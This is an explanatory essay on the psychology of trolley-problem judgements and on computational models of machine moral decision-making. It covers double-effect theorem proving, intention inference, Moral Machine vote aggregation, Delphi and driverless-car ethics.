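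*The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (Greene, Nystrom and colleagues, 2004) presented evidence that emotion sometimes competes with abstract reasoning. On this dual-process account, an automatic emotional reaction inclines people to refuse to harm one person, while slower, controlled reasoning inclines them to save the most lives. The emotional reaction is strong in the footbridge case but weak in the switch case, so most people refuse only in the footbridge case. In other experiments that fit this account, giving people a second mental task slowed their utilitarian answers, and hurrying them produced more refusals. *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020) also linked reasoning to utilitarian answers.

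A brain scan cannot show that the emotion causes the verdict, because someone might decide for other reasons that pushing is wrong and feel horrified as a result. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, therefore studied six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that people need for normal social emotions. The patients generally had normal intelligence, and people with such damage usually still know the moral rules, but these patients showed little empathy, guilt or embarrassment. If these emotions only follow from moral judgements, losing them should leave the judgements unchanged.

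The patients gave normal answers to impersonal dilemmas but approved of harm more often than healthy people in personal ones. The difference came from 13 dilemmas on which healthy people disagreed with each other, such as whether to smother one's baby to save a group of people. In these, the patients' odds of approving were 4.7 times those of healthy people. For example, if healthy people approved 40% of the time, the patients would approve 76% of the time. The patients had not lost all moral judgement, because every one of them rejected the harm in eight clearer dilemmas, such as whether to abandon a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on explicit rules, which favour saving more lives but do not allow someone to abandon a baby for convenience.

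Six patients is a small sample, but *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists nine other studies with similar results in people with frontal brain injuries or dementia. A more serious problem is that the damaged region does more than produce emotion. *Damage to ventromedial prefrontal cortex impairs judgment of harmful intent* (Young, Bechara and colleagues, 2010) found that patients with this damage also have trouble judging intentions. A patient who overlooks the agent's intentions might see little difference between pushing a man and diverting a trolley, regardless of the patient's own emotions.

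Damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory, can have the opposite effect. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that patients with this damage approved of sacrifices less often than healthy people did, and that the electrical conductance of their skin indicated stronger emotional arousal. Together, the results from the two groups of patients are good evidence that emotion affects the verdict, though not that it is the only influence.

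Gleichgerrcht and Young (2013), in *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, looked for a similar link in people without brain damage. They gave 1,339 volunteers the switch and footbridge cases and a questionnaire that scores four aspects of empathy separately. About 62% would divert the trolley and 16% would push the man. Empathic concern, meaning warmth and compassion towards people in distress, averaged 20.5 among those who would push and 24.4 among those who would not. The two groups scored about the same for taking other people's perspectives and for becoming distressed themselves. A second experiment, with 896 people and different dilemmas, gave the same result.

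Compassion seems to be the capacity that matters here, since neither cognitive empathy nor personal distress predicted who would push. But the difference in empathic concern was only about half a standard deviation, so the groups overlapped a great deal, and plenty of compassionate people would push. Empathic concern also made almost no difference in the switch case, where people who refused to divert the trolley were no more compassionate than people who would divert it but would not push.

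The emotional explanation does not easily account for the loop case. In later versions of the dual-process account, the emotional reaction is strongest when someone intends a harm and inflicts it with the force of his own body. The bystander in the loop case uses no such force, so his act should seem about as acceptable as in the switch case. In Hauser and colleagues' survey, the share of respondents who judged it acceptable was 29 percentage points lower.

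### Concern for the greater good

If people with less compassion are more willing to push, "utilitarian" may be a misleading name for their answer. Utilitarianism requires equal concern for everyone, including strangers in distant countries. *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people who approve of sacrifices have more of this concern than others.

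In the first study, 194 Americans judged four personal dilemmas. People who approved of more sacrifices tended to score higher for psychopathic traits (a correlation of 0.29) and to be more lenient about wrongdoing such as padding an expense account (0.25). In the second study, 283 people imagined getting a $100 bonus and said how much they would give to a charity for people in developing countries. Those who gave more utilitarian answers offered slightly less (a correlation of −0.12) and did not identify more strongly with humanity as a whole. Controlling for psychopathic traits weakened the link with smaller donations, but utilitarian answers were still not associated with larger ones.

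These correlations are weak. Psychopathic traits and empathic concern together explained only 10% of the variation in how wrong people thought the sacrifices were. The results therefore do not show that everyone who would push is callous, though they do show that willingness to push is not a sign of unusual benevolence. *Sidetracked by trolleys* also reports that people's answers depend on whether the victims are compatriots or foreigners, a difference that should not matter to an impartial judge.

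Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues (2018), in *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good*, replied that the usual scoring runs two things together. Someone may approve of a sacrifice because he cares about the five or because he doesn't much mind harming the one. To separate these, the researchers used process dissociation, a method that adds dilemmas in which the harm would not bring about a better outcome. It assumes that concern for outcomes decides a person's answer with probability *U*, and that when it does not, an aversion to harm decides it with probability *D*:

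P(rejects harm that does no overall good) = *U* + (1 − *U*) · *D*

P(rejects harm that saves more people) = (1 − *U*) · *D*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *U*. The table applies the method to two invented people.

| | Rejects harm that does no overall good | Rejects harm that saves more people | *U* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Ben | 60% | 20% | 0.40 | 0.33 |

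Ben gives the utilitarian answer 80% of the time and Anna only 50%, although they care equally about outcomes, because Ben minds harming people less. Conway and colleagues found this pattern in their data, where antisocial traits were associated with a weaker aversion to causing harm but not with a stronger preference for better outcomes. They also found that ordinary people's utilitarian answers partly reflect a moral concern to minimise harm.

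Philosophers who call themselves utilitarians or consequentialists were also reported to be especially likely to endorse sacrificing one person to save others. This is little evidence of how other people reason, because, as *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* points out, a philosopher and a layperson can give the same answer for different reasons. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* later treated willingness to harm and impartial concern as separate dimensions, which are independent in the general public but closely linked among moral philosophers.

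Both sides can therefore be right about part of the evidence. Someone may approve of pushing one person to save five out of concern for the five or indifference to the one, and a single answer, whether from a person or a machine, does not show which.

### Actions with a bad history

The dual-process account doesn't explain why pushing a man triggers a strong emotional reaction and throwing a switch does not. The psychologist Fiery Cushman offered an explanation in *Action, Outcome, and Value*, a 2013 paper that borrows from reinforcement learning. An agent can choose an action in a model-based way, by predicting and evaluating its consequences. It can also choose in a model-free way, by looking up a stored value that reflects how well the action turned out before. The model-free method is faster but ignores anything unusual about the present situation.

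A common rule for updating a stored value is

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

Suppose that adults scold a child whenever she pushes someone, that each scolding is worth −10, and that her learning rate is 0.2. The stored value of pushing falls from 0 to −2 after the first scolding, −3.6 after the second and about −8.9 after the tenth. Years later she stands on the footbridge. Her model of the outcome gives pushing a value of +4, for a net gain of four lives, but the stored value is −8.9, so she refuses. Hardly anyone has a history of punishment for throwing railway switches, so in the switch case only the outcome counts. (All these numbers are invented.)

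A 2012 experiment by Cushman and colleagues supports the idea of a stored aversion to actions. People pretended to hurt someone, such as by hitting a fake leg with a hammer. They knew nobody would be hurt, but their bodies showed more signs of stress than when they watched someone else do the same thing. Since the outcome was harmless in both cases, the aversion seems to have come from performing the action.

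The explanation appeals to designers because many artificial agents already learn this way. But an aversion learned this way would be unreliable in a machine. An agent with a large penalty for pushing might fail to push a child out of the path of a bus, and an agent whose training never included pushing would have no aversion to it.

The loop case is again a problem, because the bystander's movement is the same as in the switch case and has the same history. A learned penalty for planning to hit somebody could solve this, since adults punish deliberate harm more severely than accidents. But a learner can acquire that penalty only if it can tell which effects of a plan are steps towards the goal and which are by-products.

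### A grammar of means and side effects

The legal scholar John Mikhail made this distinction central to his account. In his 2007 paper *Universal moral grammar*, he compared moral judgement with the ability to recognise a grammatical sentence. Most English speakers can tell that a sentence is wrong without being able to state the rule it breaks. Mikhail thinks people likewise apply moral rules they cannot state, and Hauser and colleagues found that many people could not give an adequate reason for treating the trolley cases differently.

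On Mikhail's account, people first turn the story into a tree diagram. They put the events in order, work out what causes what, and identify each effect as good or bad. The events that lead to the agent's goal form the trunk, and side effects branch off it. In the footbridge case, the trunk runs from pushing the man to the trolley hitting him, and then to the rescue of the five. In the switch case, the trunk runs from throwing the switch to the trolley turning, and then to the rescue, while the collision with the workman is on a branch.

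People then apply rules that resemble legal ones. One prohibits battery, which means touching or striking someone without consent. The doctrine of double effect permits battery that is only a side effect of achieving a sufficient good. No stage requires emotion, and Mikhail suspects that people's horror at pushing the man may result from the judgement.

Independent evidence supports the view that intentions matter in this way. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) note that moral judgements can change greatly depending on whether someone intended the good or the bad effects of an action. A person who hits a neighbour while raising her hand to answer a question seems less blameworthy if she wanted to answer than if she wanted to hit him. But a person still has to draw Mikhail's diagrams, so they are not a working program.

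### Double effect as a program

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) expresses the doctrine in a formal logic so that a theorem prover can apply it. A theorem prover is a program that derives conclusions from axioms. This one approves an action only if it meets four conditions close to the textbook ones. Two are more exact than the textbook versions. Total benefit minus total harm must exceed a chosen threshold, and the agent must intend at least one good effect and no bad ones.

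They also proposed that the agent should wish the situation were different, but left this condition out of the program because it requires difficult reasoning about what might have been.

The program needs a definition of "means" to check that no harm is a means to the good result. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord go through the program's description of the world, delete every statement about the things a bad effect involves, and check whether the good effect still follows. If it does, the bad effect was only a side effect; otherwise, it was a means.

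The simulation of the switch and footbridge cases used two people on the main track instead of five, a value of −1 for each death, and a threshold of 0.5. Diverting the trolley met all four conditions. Pushing the man failed only the condition about means, because the trolley would not stop without him. The program reached these verdicts in a few seconds.

The researchers specified that the agent ought to save the two people, and the system derived the agent's intention from that obligation. Testing a real machine against the doctrine of double effect would require access to the machine's intentions, which are not always obvious from its behaviour. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving systems that each hit a dog to avoid a person. One has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can, so only the other complies with the doctrine.

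### Inferring what someone intended

People usually have to infer intentions from actions. *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) presents a model of how people might do this. The model represents the agent's decision as a network of choices, events and payoffs, and assumes that the agent picks the plan with the highest expected utility.

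The model infers what the agent intended by removing part of the network and planning again. If the best plan changes, the agent intended the removed part, and otherwise that part was a side effect. The table shows the result when saving the five adds 5 to a plan's value, the one man's death subtracts 1, and acting itself subtracts a tiny amount. Doing nothing has a value of 0.

| Case | Part removed | Value of throwing the switch, before its tiny cost | Still worth throwing? | Was that part intended? |
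|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Benefit of saving the five | −1 | No | Yes |
| Switch | Hitting and killing the man | 5 | Yes | No |
| Loop | Hitting the man | 0 | No | Yes |
| Loop | The man's death, but not the collision | 5 | Yes | No |

On this model, the bystander in the loop case intends the trolley to hit the man but does not intend him to die. The researchers did not model the footbridge case, but the same reasoning gives the same result, because the plan requires the trolley to hit the man and would work just as well if he survived. Foot raised this problem with her example of cavers who claim that they meant only to blow a man into small pieces, not to kill him. The model rules out this absurd excuse only if it counts being hit by a trolley as a harm in itself.

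An observer doesn't know what the agent values, so the model works backwards from the action with Bayes's rule, as Houlihan and colleagues' model does for game-show players:

P(intention, desires, norms | action) ∝ P(action | intention) · P(intention | desires, norms) · P(desires, norms)

Suppose Hank diverts a trolley from one stranger towards two. Few decent motives would lead him to do that, so the model raises the probability that he wanted the two dead. If the person he saved was his brother, a more innocent explanation is that he puts people he loves first.

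The model then combines the chance that Hank intended harm, *h*, with the number of lives saved minus the number lost:

permissibility = 0.8 · *S*(7 · (0.3 − *h*)) + 0.2 · *S*(0.3 · net lives saved)

Here *S* is a curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, with *S*(0) = 0.5. The values of *h* in this example are invented. If Hank saves five people and one dies, and *h* is 0.1, the two terms are 0.8 × 0.80 and 0.2 × 0.77, and the permissibility is about 0.80. If he saves one and five die, and *h* is 0.6, the permissibility is about 0.13.

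Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked 100 people about 11 versions of the switch case, with one, two or five strangers or Hank's brother on the tracks. The model's output had a correlation of 0.97 with people's answers, and a simpler version with three adjustable numbers instead of five reached 0.95. The fit is close, but all 11 versions use the same layout, in which hitting the person on the side track is never a means to saving anyone. The result supports the model's account of how people infer motives, but does not test its account of means and side effects. For the loop case, the researchers only noted that people find it less permissible than the switch case, which is consistent with the model.

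### One test for all three cases

The structural accounts all depend on whether the plan would still work if the victim were absent. It would in the switch case but not in the loop or footbridge cases, so the loop case falls in the same category as the footbridge case.

| | Switch | Loop | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the plan work without the victim? | Yes | No | No |
| Verdict if harm as a means is always wrong | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong |
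| Verdict if only harm by bodily force is wrong | Permissible | Permissible | Wrong |
| People who call it permissible (Hauser and colleagues) | 85% | 56% | 12% |

Neither rule reproduces the survey results. People are almost evenly divided on the loop case, which they judge worse than the switch case but far better than the footbridge case.

Hauser and colleagues also tested a fourth case, with the same looping track but a heavy object behind the man. The object would stop the trolley without him, so his death is a side effect. In this case, 72% of people said diverting the trolley was permissible, 16 points more than in the ordinary loop case. This suggests that people care whether the man is used as a means, even when nobody pushes him. The gap between the loop and footbridge cases is much larger, at 44 points, and the absent-victim test can't explain it because the man is a means in both.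 Bodily force, or a learned aversion to pushing, is a more plausible explanation.

Some philosophers have tried to relax the doctrine of double effect so that it permits the loop case. Kamm's doctrine of triple effect allows a harm that helps bring about the good, provided the agent does not intend the harm. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord discuss this version, but it would be hard to add to their program. Their two simulations differed only in the condition about means, so dropping that condition to permit the loop case would also permit the push. The program would need another way to distinguish the man who pushes, who intends harm, from the man who throws the switch, who does not.

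The absent-victim test also goes wrong when the victim is an obstacle. If the fat man in Foot's cave were absent, the cavers could walk out, so the test counts blowing him up as a side effect. It gives the same result for killing a baby whose crying would reveal a group's hiding place to soldiers, because the group would be safe without the baby. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use a better method, which is to remove the event instead of the person. If the dynamite did not move the man, there would be no point in lighting it, so moving him is part of the plan.

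### Adding empathy to double effect

A rule that gives extra weight to harm used as a means, instead of forbidding it, can place the loop case between the other two. *A Model of Empathy to Shape Trolley Problem Moral Judgements* (Wilson and Scheutz, 2015) uses a rule of this kind and adds empathy to it. The paper combines two lines of work that researchers have mostly pursued separately, one on caring about others and one on judging what it is permissible to do to them.

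Their model lists the facts that become true as an action unfolds, such as "the trolley hits one person", and gives each a utility *u*. It then adds them up:

score of an action = Σ *m* · *u*

The multiplier *m* is 1 for most facts and larger for facts that are means to the goal. In the model, an action with a higher score is more permissible, and acting is preferable to doing nothing if it scores higher. The table is an invented example that uses a multiplier of 10 and leaves out minor facts, such as the trolley's movement.

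| Fact | Switch | Loop | Footbridge | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people alive | 3 | 3 | 3 | |
| One man alive | | | | 1 |
| Pushing the man | | | −0.5 × 10 | |
| Trolley hits the man | −1 | −1 × 10 | −1 × 10 | |
| One man dead | −2 | −2 | −2 | |
| Trolley hits the five | | | | −3 |
| Five people dead | | | | −10 |
| Total | 0 | −9 | −14 | −12 |

With these numbers, diverting the trolley is clearly better than doing nothing in the switch case and slightly better in the loop case, while pushing is worse than doing nothing. The push carries a larger penalty than throwing the switch on to the loop because it is a second harmful act on the way to the goal.

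Wilson and Scheutz compared their model's scores with Mikhail's data on six trolley cases and found a correlation of 0.949. People were almost evenly split on one case, with 48% approving of the action, and the model scored that action about the same as doing nothing. However, the comparison covers only six cases, and Wilson and Scheutz ranked the utilities by intuition and marked by hand which facts were means.

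They then multiplied the utility of each fact about a person by an empathy weight:

empathy weight = cognitive empathy × emotional empathy × prosocial concern

Cognitive empathy is constant because the model assumes everyone on the tracks is afraid. Emotional empathy is higher for people more closely related to the agent, and prosocial concern is higher for a two-year-old than for an adult. The weight for an adult stranger is 1.

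In the example, if the man on the side track has a weight *e*, diverting the trolley scores 3 − 3*e* and doing nothing scores *e* − 13. Diverting scores higher only if *e* is below 4. If the weight were 2 for a cousin and 5 for a brother, the agent would sacrifice the cousin but not the brother.

People show a similar tendency. Wilson and Scheutz compared the model with a survey by Bleske-Rechek and colleagues, which varied the age of the person on the side track and how closely that person was related to the respondent. The model's preference for diverting the trolley correlated at 0.85 with the share of respondents who said they would divert it. In every version where the model preferred to do nothing, fewer than half of respondents said they would throw the switch.

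The result shows that people favour relatives and small children, but not that empathy is the reason. Nobody measured the respondents' empathy. Wilson and Scheutz set the weights from age and family relationship, so a sense of duty to one's family would explain the data equally well. They acknowledge that they need more evidence that the effect comes from empathy.

The weight also doesn't explain why less compassionate people are more willing to push. If an agent cares more about everyone, every number in the example grows by the same factor, so the order of the options stays the same. To match Gleichgerrcht and Young's results, extra compassion would have to go mainly to the man on the bridge rather than the five on the track. That would be another case of Bloom's spotlight, and the refusal to push, which many people regard as respect for the man's rights, would partly reflect favouritism.

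### Imagined trolleys and real mice

All these models are designed to match what people say about imaginary emergencies. Koenigs and colleagues asked people what they would do, while Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked what it was permissible for Hank to do. People may answer these questions differently, and neither answer necessarily matches what they would do in a real emergency.

In 2018, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets published an experiment in which each participant stood in front of two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. Participants believed that a machine was about to give the five mice a very painful but harmless electric shock, and that pressing a button would send the shock to the single mouse instead. The shock was fake. Other people only imagined the same situation and said what they would do.

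Of the participants who only imagined the choice, 34% said they would leave the button alone, compared with 16% of those who faced the mice. Participants' answers to a set of standard dilemmas did not predict who would press the button, but they did predict some aspects of how people experienced the choice, including how uncomfortable they felt.

A shock to a mouse is much less serious than a person's death, and pressing a button is more like the switch case than the footbridge case, so the experiment can't show whether people who say they would push a man really would. It does suggest that people's answers to trolley problems reveal more about how they think and feel about a dilemma than about what they will do. A machine that learned to copy the imagined choices in this experiment would let the five mice be shocked about twice as often as people did when they believed the mice were in danger.

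## Learning moral choices from people's votes, and the case of driverless cars

Wilson and Scheutz ranked the utilities in their trolley model by intuition. A designer could instead estimate utilities from other people's choices. She would describe each outcome by a list of features, such as how many people die and how many of them are children, and ask people to choose between pairs of outcomes. A program would give each feature a weight and score each outcome by adding up its weighted features. It would then adjust the weights until the outcomes people chose usually had the higher scores. The program could use the final weights to score outcomes that nobody had judged.

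This takes a great many answers, and the largest collection is about driverless cars.

### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories, collected through a website that opened in June 2016. In each session, participants judged 13 dilemmas in which a driverless car could not avoid a fatal crash. The car would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved, and participants clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each group had one to five members, drawn from 20 types of character that included a pregnant woman, a male executive, a homeless person and a dog.

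The website varied nine factors: the characters' species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. The researchers estimated the effect of age, for example, by subtracting the probability that participants spared the old from the probability that they spared the young. Because the site mixed the factors at random, differences in the other factors tended to cancel out. The result for age was 0.49, which means that participants choosing between young and old characters spared the young about three times out of four.

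The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Participants also favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people, though less strongly. The preference for staying on course was among the weakest, although the difference between killing and letting die makes the switch case hard for philosophers.

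Awad and colleagues then grouped 130 countries by their preferences and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster includes Latin America and France. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, where the preference for sparing humans over pets was also weaker. Participants from countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare jaywalkers, and those from more unequal countries gave more weight to social status.

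The participants chose to take part, so they do not represent their countries, and the researchers warn policymakers not to treat the data as the final word on what society wants. The scenarios also all resemble the switch case, because the car never needs to hit one group in order to save the other. The answers therefore can't show how people would want a car to act when harming some people is the means of saving others. Researchers have since put the same scenarios to language models.

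### From many voters to one decision

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used this website's data to build a system that chooses between crashes. They had 18.25 million comparisons from 1.3 million people, whom they call voters.

They describe each outcome by 22 features: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many there are of each of the 20 types. They also add the total number of characters. Next, they fit a separate set of weights to each voter's choices. The model assumes that voters are somewhat inconsistent, so a higher score makes a choice more likely but not certain:

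P(voter prefers outcome X to outcome Z) = Φ(score of X − score of Z)

Here Φ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.84 when X is ahead by 1. The researchers then average the weights of all the voters. When a car faces a crash, it uses the average weights to score every available outcome and chooses the one with the highest score.

Suppose a car's brakes fail. If it stays on course, it will kill two men crossing on a red light. If it swerves, it will kill a girl in the car. The table gives invented weights for three voters and leaves out the other features. The weights for deaths are negative because deaths make an outcome worse.

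| | Each man killed | Each girl killed | Victims crossing illegally | Score if the men die | Score if the girl dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | −1.5 | −1.8 | 0.2 | −2.8 | −1.8 |
| Voter 2 | −1.2 | −1.3 | 0.1 | −2.3 | −1.3 |
| Voter 3 | −0.3 | −3.8 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −3.8 |
| Average | −1.0 | −2.3 | 0.2 | −1.8 | −2.3 |

The car stays on course and kills the men, although two of the three voters would usually save them. In a vote, those two would each choose to save the men 84% of the time and the third almost never would, so the men would get 56% of the votes on average. Averaging the weights produces the opposite result because the third voter's weight for a girl is extreme, and the average depends on how strongly each voter feels as well as how many voters agree.

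Noothigattu and colleagues average the weights because a car has only a split second to decide and cannot run 1.3 million models in that time. They also prove that, once a single set of weights stands for all the voters, the highest-scoring outcome is at least a joint winner under most common voting rules. To test how often averaging changes the result, they compared the system's choices with the results of votes by a sample of the individual models. The two matched 98.2% of the time with two possible outcomes and 95.1% with ten, so reversals like the one in the table seem uncommon.

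That test compares the average with the individual models, not with people. The individual models may be inaccurate, because the system has to estimate 23 weights from only about 14 comparisons per voter. In a simulation with 20 weights and 30 comparisons per voter, the fitted models picked the right winner only 74.6% of the time. The researchers expect much of this error to cancel out across so many voters. They also cite later work that improved predictions by assuming voters' weights come from a common distribution, so each person's answers help estimate everyone else's weights.

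More answers would not fix the list of features, which includes who dies but not whether the car has to swerve to kill them. The system would therefore choose the same victims whichever way the car was heading, and it can't represent the distinction between killing and letting die, or the doctrine of double effect. Noothigattu and colleagues themselves doubt whether gender and profession should help to decide who lives, and they note that the data contain nothing about probabilities or degrees of harm.

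The method may suit everyday decisions better. Some of the same researchers worked with a Pittsburgh charity, 412 Food Rescue, on deciding which organisations should receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many made up to 100 comparisons each, and the fitted models predicted their choices about 90% of the time. These voters knew the subject and had to live with the results, unlike visitors to the Moral Machine, who had no particular knowledge of road safety and nothing at stake.

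With a single average, a minority may also never get its way, however many decisions the system makes. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) examines voting rules for a long series of decisions and tests them on the Moral Machine data, using a model of each country as a voter. It warns that these results do not show that such models are fit to automate moral reasoning.

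### Delphi and everyday judgements

A list of 22 features might be enough for a crash scenario on a website, but nobody could write such a list for daily life. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, instead had a language model learn what matters from examples. They trained the model, Delphi, on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, which they compiled from existing collections. Delphi takes a short description in ordinary English and returns a phrase such as "it's rude". It labels killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong.

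Delphi agreed with crowdworkers 92.8% of the time on situations it had not seen in training, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, a general-purpose model. The comparison favours Delphi because it had learned from other examples in the same collections, while GPT-4 was given none. GPT-3, an older model, improved from 60.2% to 82.8% when its prompt included examples. The result shows that a network can learn one group's judgements well. According to Jiang and colleagues, the crowdworkers were mainly educated, white and in the United States.

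When the public tried an early version of Delphi in 2021, its mistakes soon became famous. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated it okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, but not $15 billion. Visitors also got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers, and its makers added a disclaimer within days. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that Delphi had trouble judging unlawful acts, such as running a red light when in a hurry. Delphi also labelled eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there find it offensive.

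Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for prejudice with statements such as "poor people have the right to own property", which paired 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people. Delphi rejected 1.3% of the statements overall, but about 6% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the researchers added "should" to the statements, the overall rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the errors may therefore reflect what Delphi had learned about how the world treats poor people rather than how it should treat them.

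The researchers tried two fixes. First, they collected questions that the public had put to Delphi, many of them about race and gender, asked crowdworkers to correct the answers, and trained a new version on the results. This reduced the rate at which Delphi rejected rights from 1.3% to 0.7%. Second, they combined Delphi's judgements with written rules such as "do not kill". A program breaks a description like "genocide if it creates jobs" into parts, judges each part, and chooses the verdict that conflicts least with the rules and the other judgements. This improved accuracy by 3.7% on provocative questions and lowered it by 2.0% on ordinary ones.

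### Common opinion as a training target

One argument for learning from many people is that their individual errors would cancel out. Noothigattu and colleagues quote an earlier paper by Conitzer and colleagues suggesting that a combined system might therefore be morally better than any individual. This is plausible for errors in different directions, such as one voter's dislike of cyclists and another's dislike of drivers. But if most voters share a prejudice, averaging preserves it, and a larger sample increases the system's confidence without correcting the prejudice.

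*A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat et al., 2021) goes further. Delphi's makers had presented the system as descriptive ethics, a record of what people think. Talat and colleagues reply that a system which draws general principles from individual judgements and applies them to new situations is doing normative ethics, because its answers are claims about what is right. An opinion isn't correct just because many people hold it. Delphi's wording adds to the problem. A descriptive system could have reported that 80% of a group of American crowdworkers would call an act wrong, but Delphi's output is just "it's wrong".

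Jiang and colleagues maintain in the 2025 version that Delphi predicts people's judgements and does not state moral truths. They publish the judgements without endorsing them, and say that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's daily decisions. This is a reasonable defence of Delphi as a research tool, but a weaker one for the uses they recommend. For example, they used Delphi to choose the most morally positive sentences for a story-writing program, so its predictions determine what the program writes.

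Jiang and colleagues' test of prejudice also needs a standard other than common opinion. They counted every right the model rejected as an error, without asking whether the crowdworkers would have rejected it too. They were right to do so, but it means they were correcting people's opinions as well as predicting them. They largely accept this. They took the idea of learning from many people's judgements from an early paper by the philosopher John Rawls, who later argued that ethics must use principles to correct judgements and judgements to correct principles. Votes can supply the judgements, but somebody still has to choose the principles and decide when they override the votes.

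### What trolley cases leave out of driving

With cars, people may also be voting on the wrong question. Wilks complains in *A moral companion* that trolley cases now dominate discussion of automated cars without settling whom a car should hit in any concrete case.

Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, point out that the bystander at the switch decides alone and on the spot, while engineers, companies and regulators decide how a car will behave long before any crash. They also have to consider who will be legally responsible, which trolley cases leave out. And the bystander knows what each choice will do, whereas a car has only probabilities. It might estimate a 70% chance that the shape ahead is a child and a 5% chance that swerving would kill its passenger. A designer could multiply the Moral Machine's weights by these probabilities, but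 this assumes that people regard a 1% risk to each of 100 pedestrians as just as bad as one certain death, which the Moral Machine didn't test.

Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, adds that the assumptions of a trolley case are in tension, because the car must have too little control to avoid a crash but enough to select whom it hits. He thinks ordinary driving raises more important questions, such as how fast to approach a pedestrian crossing when something blocks the view. A slightly lower speed makes little difference on one journey, but every car with the same software will repeat the choice at every such crossing.

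De Freitas and colleagues (2020), in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, argue that true dilemmas are rare, hard for a car to detect and hard to act on. The first two problems make each other worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one emergency in a million is a true dilemma and that the software wrongly reports a dilemma in one ordinary emergency in a thousand. It would then raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real dilemma, and in each one the car might steer at somebody when it could have braked. Any rule for choosing victims could therefore do more harm through false alarms than it prevented in real dilemmas.

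Awad and colleagues anticipated some of these objections. They concede that certainty about who is in the road and who will die is technologically unrealistic, and say they assumed it to keep the study manageable. To the objection that such dilemmas are rare, they reply that nobody knows how often they will occur, and that people need to agree on what a car should do however seldom they happen. They also expect a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child. That is a good reason for a company to have an answer ready, but it doesn't justify building a victim-selecting routine into the car, because the answer could be that the car always brakes as hard as it can and stays in its lane.

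### The wish for equal treatment

The website also made people choose between the two sides. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) added a third option, that the car should treat both sides equally. Most people chose it, and wanted cars to ignore features such as age, gender and status.

This result and the strong preference for the young could both be true of the same population, although they seem to contradict each other. The effect of age would be 0.49 if everyone spared the young about three times out of four, but also if 49% of people always spared the young and the other 51% ignored age. The researchers mention that participants could follow a simple rule, such as always letting the car go straight on. Anyone who did so would have treated young and old equally, but an average over all participants doesn't show how many did.

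Bigman and Gray's result suggests which features a designer should leave out, but it does not determine what a car should do either. "Treat them equally" could mean tossing a coin, staying on course, or counting lives and ignoring everything else, and these rules often lead to different choices.

Official rules are similar. In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving put human life ahead of animal life and prohibited any distinction between victims by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues note that it left open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. Germany included the ban on weighing personal features in its 2021 law on autonomous driving, and the European Union included a similar ban in its 2022 technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a general standard that these vehicles should be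 at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and does not rank victims.

A voting system could comply with the German rule if its designers removed the character types and refitted the weights. Noothigattu and colleagues intended legal constraints to apply first, with votes used only to decide what the law leaves open. In a German crash, the votes would then decide little more than how to weigh the number of people on each side.

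### Sharing out small risks

Even a driverless car that never faces a true dilemma routinely divides risk between people. When it overtakes a cyclist, giving her more room moves its passenger closer to the oncoming traffic. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that such cases, where harm is possible but not inevitable, are more common than unavoidable crashes.

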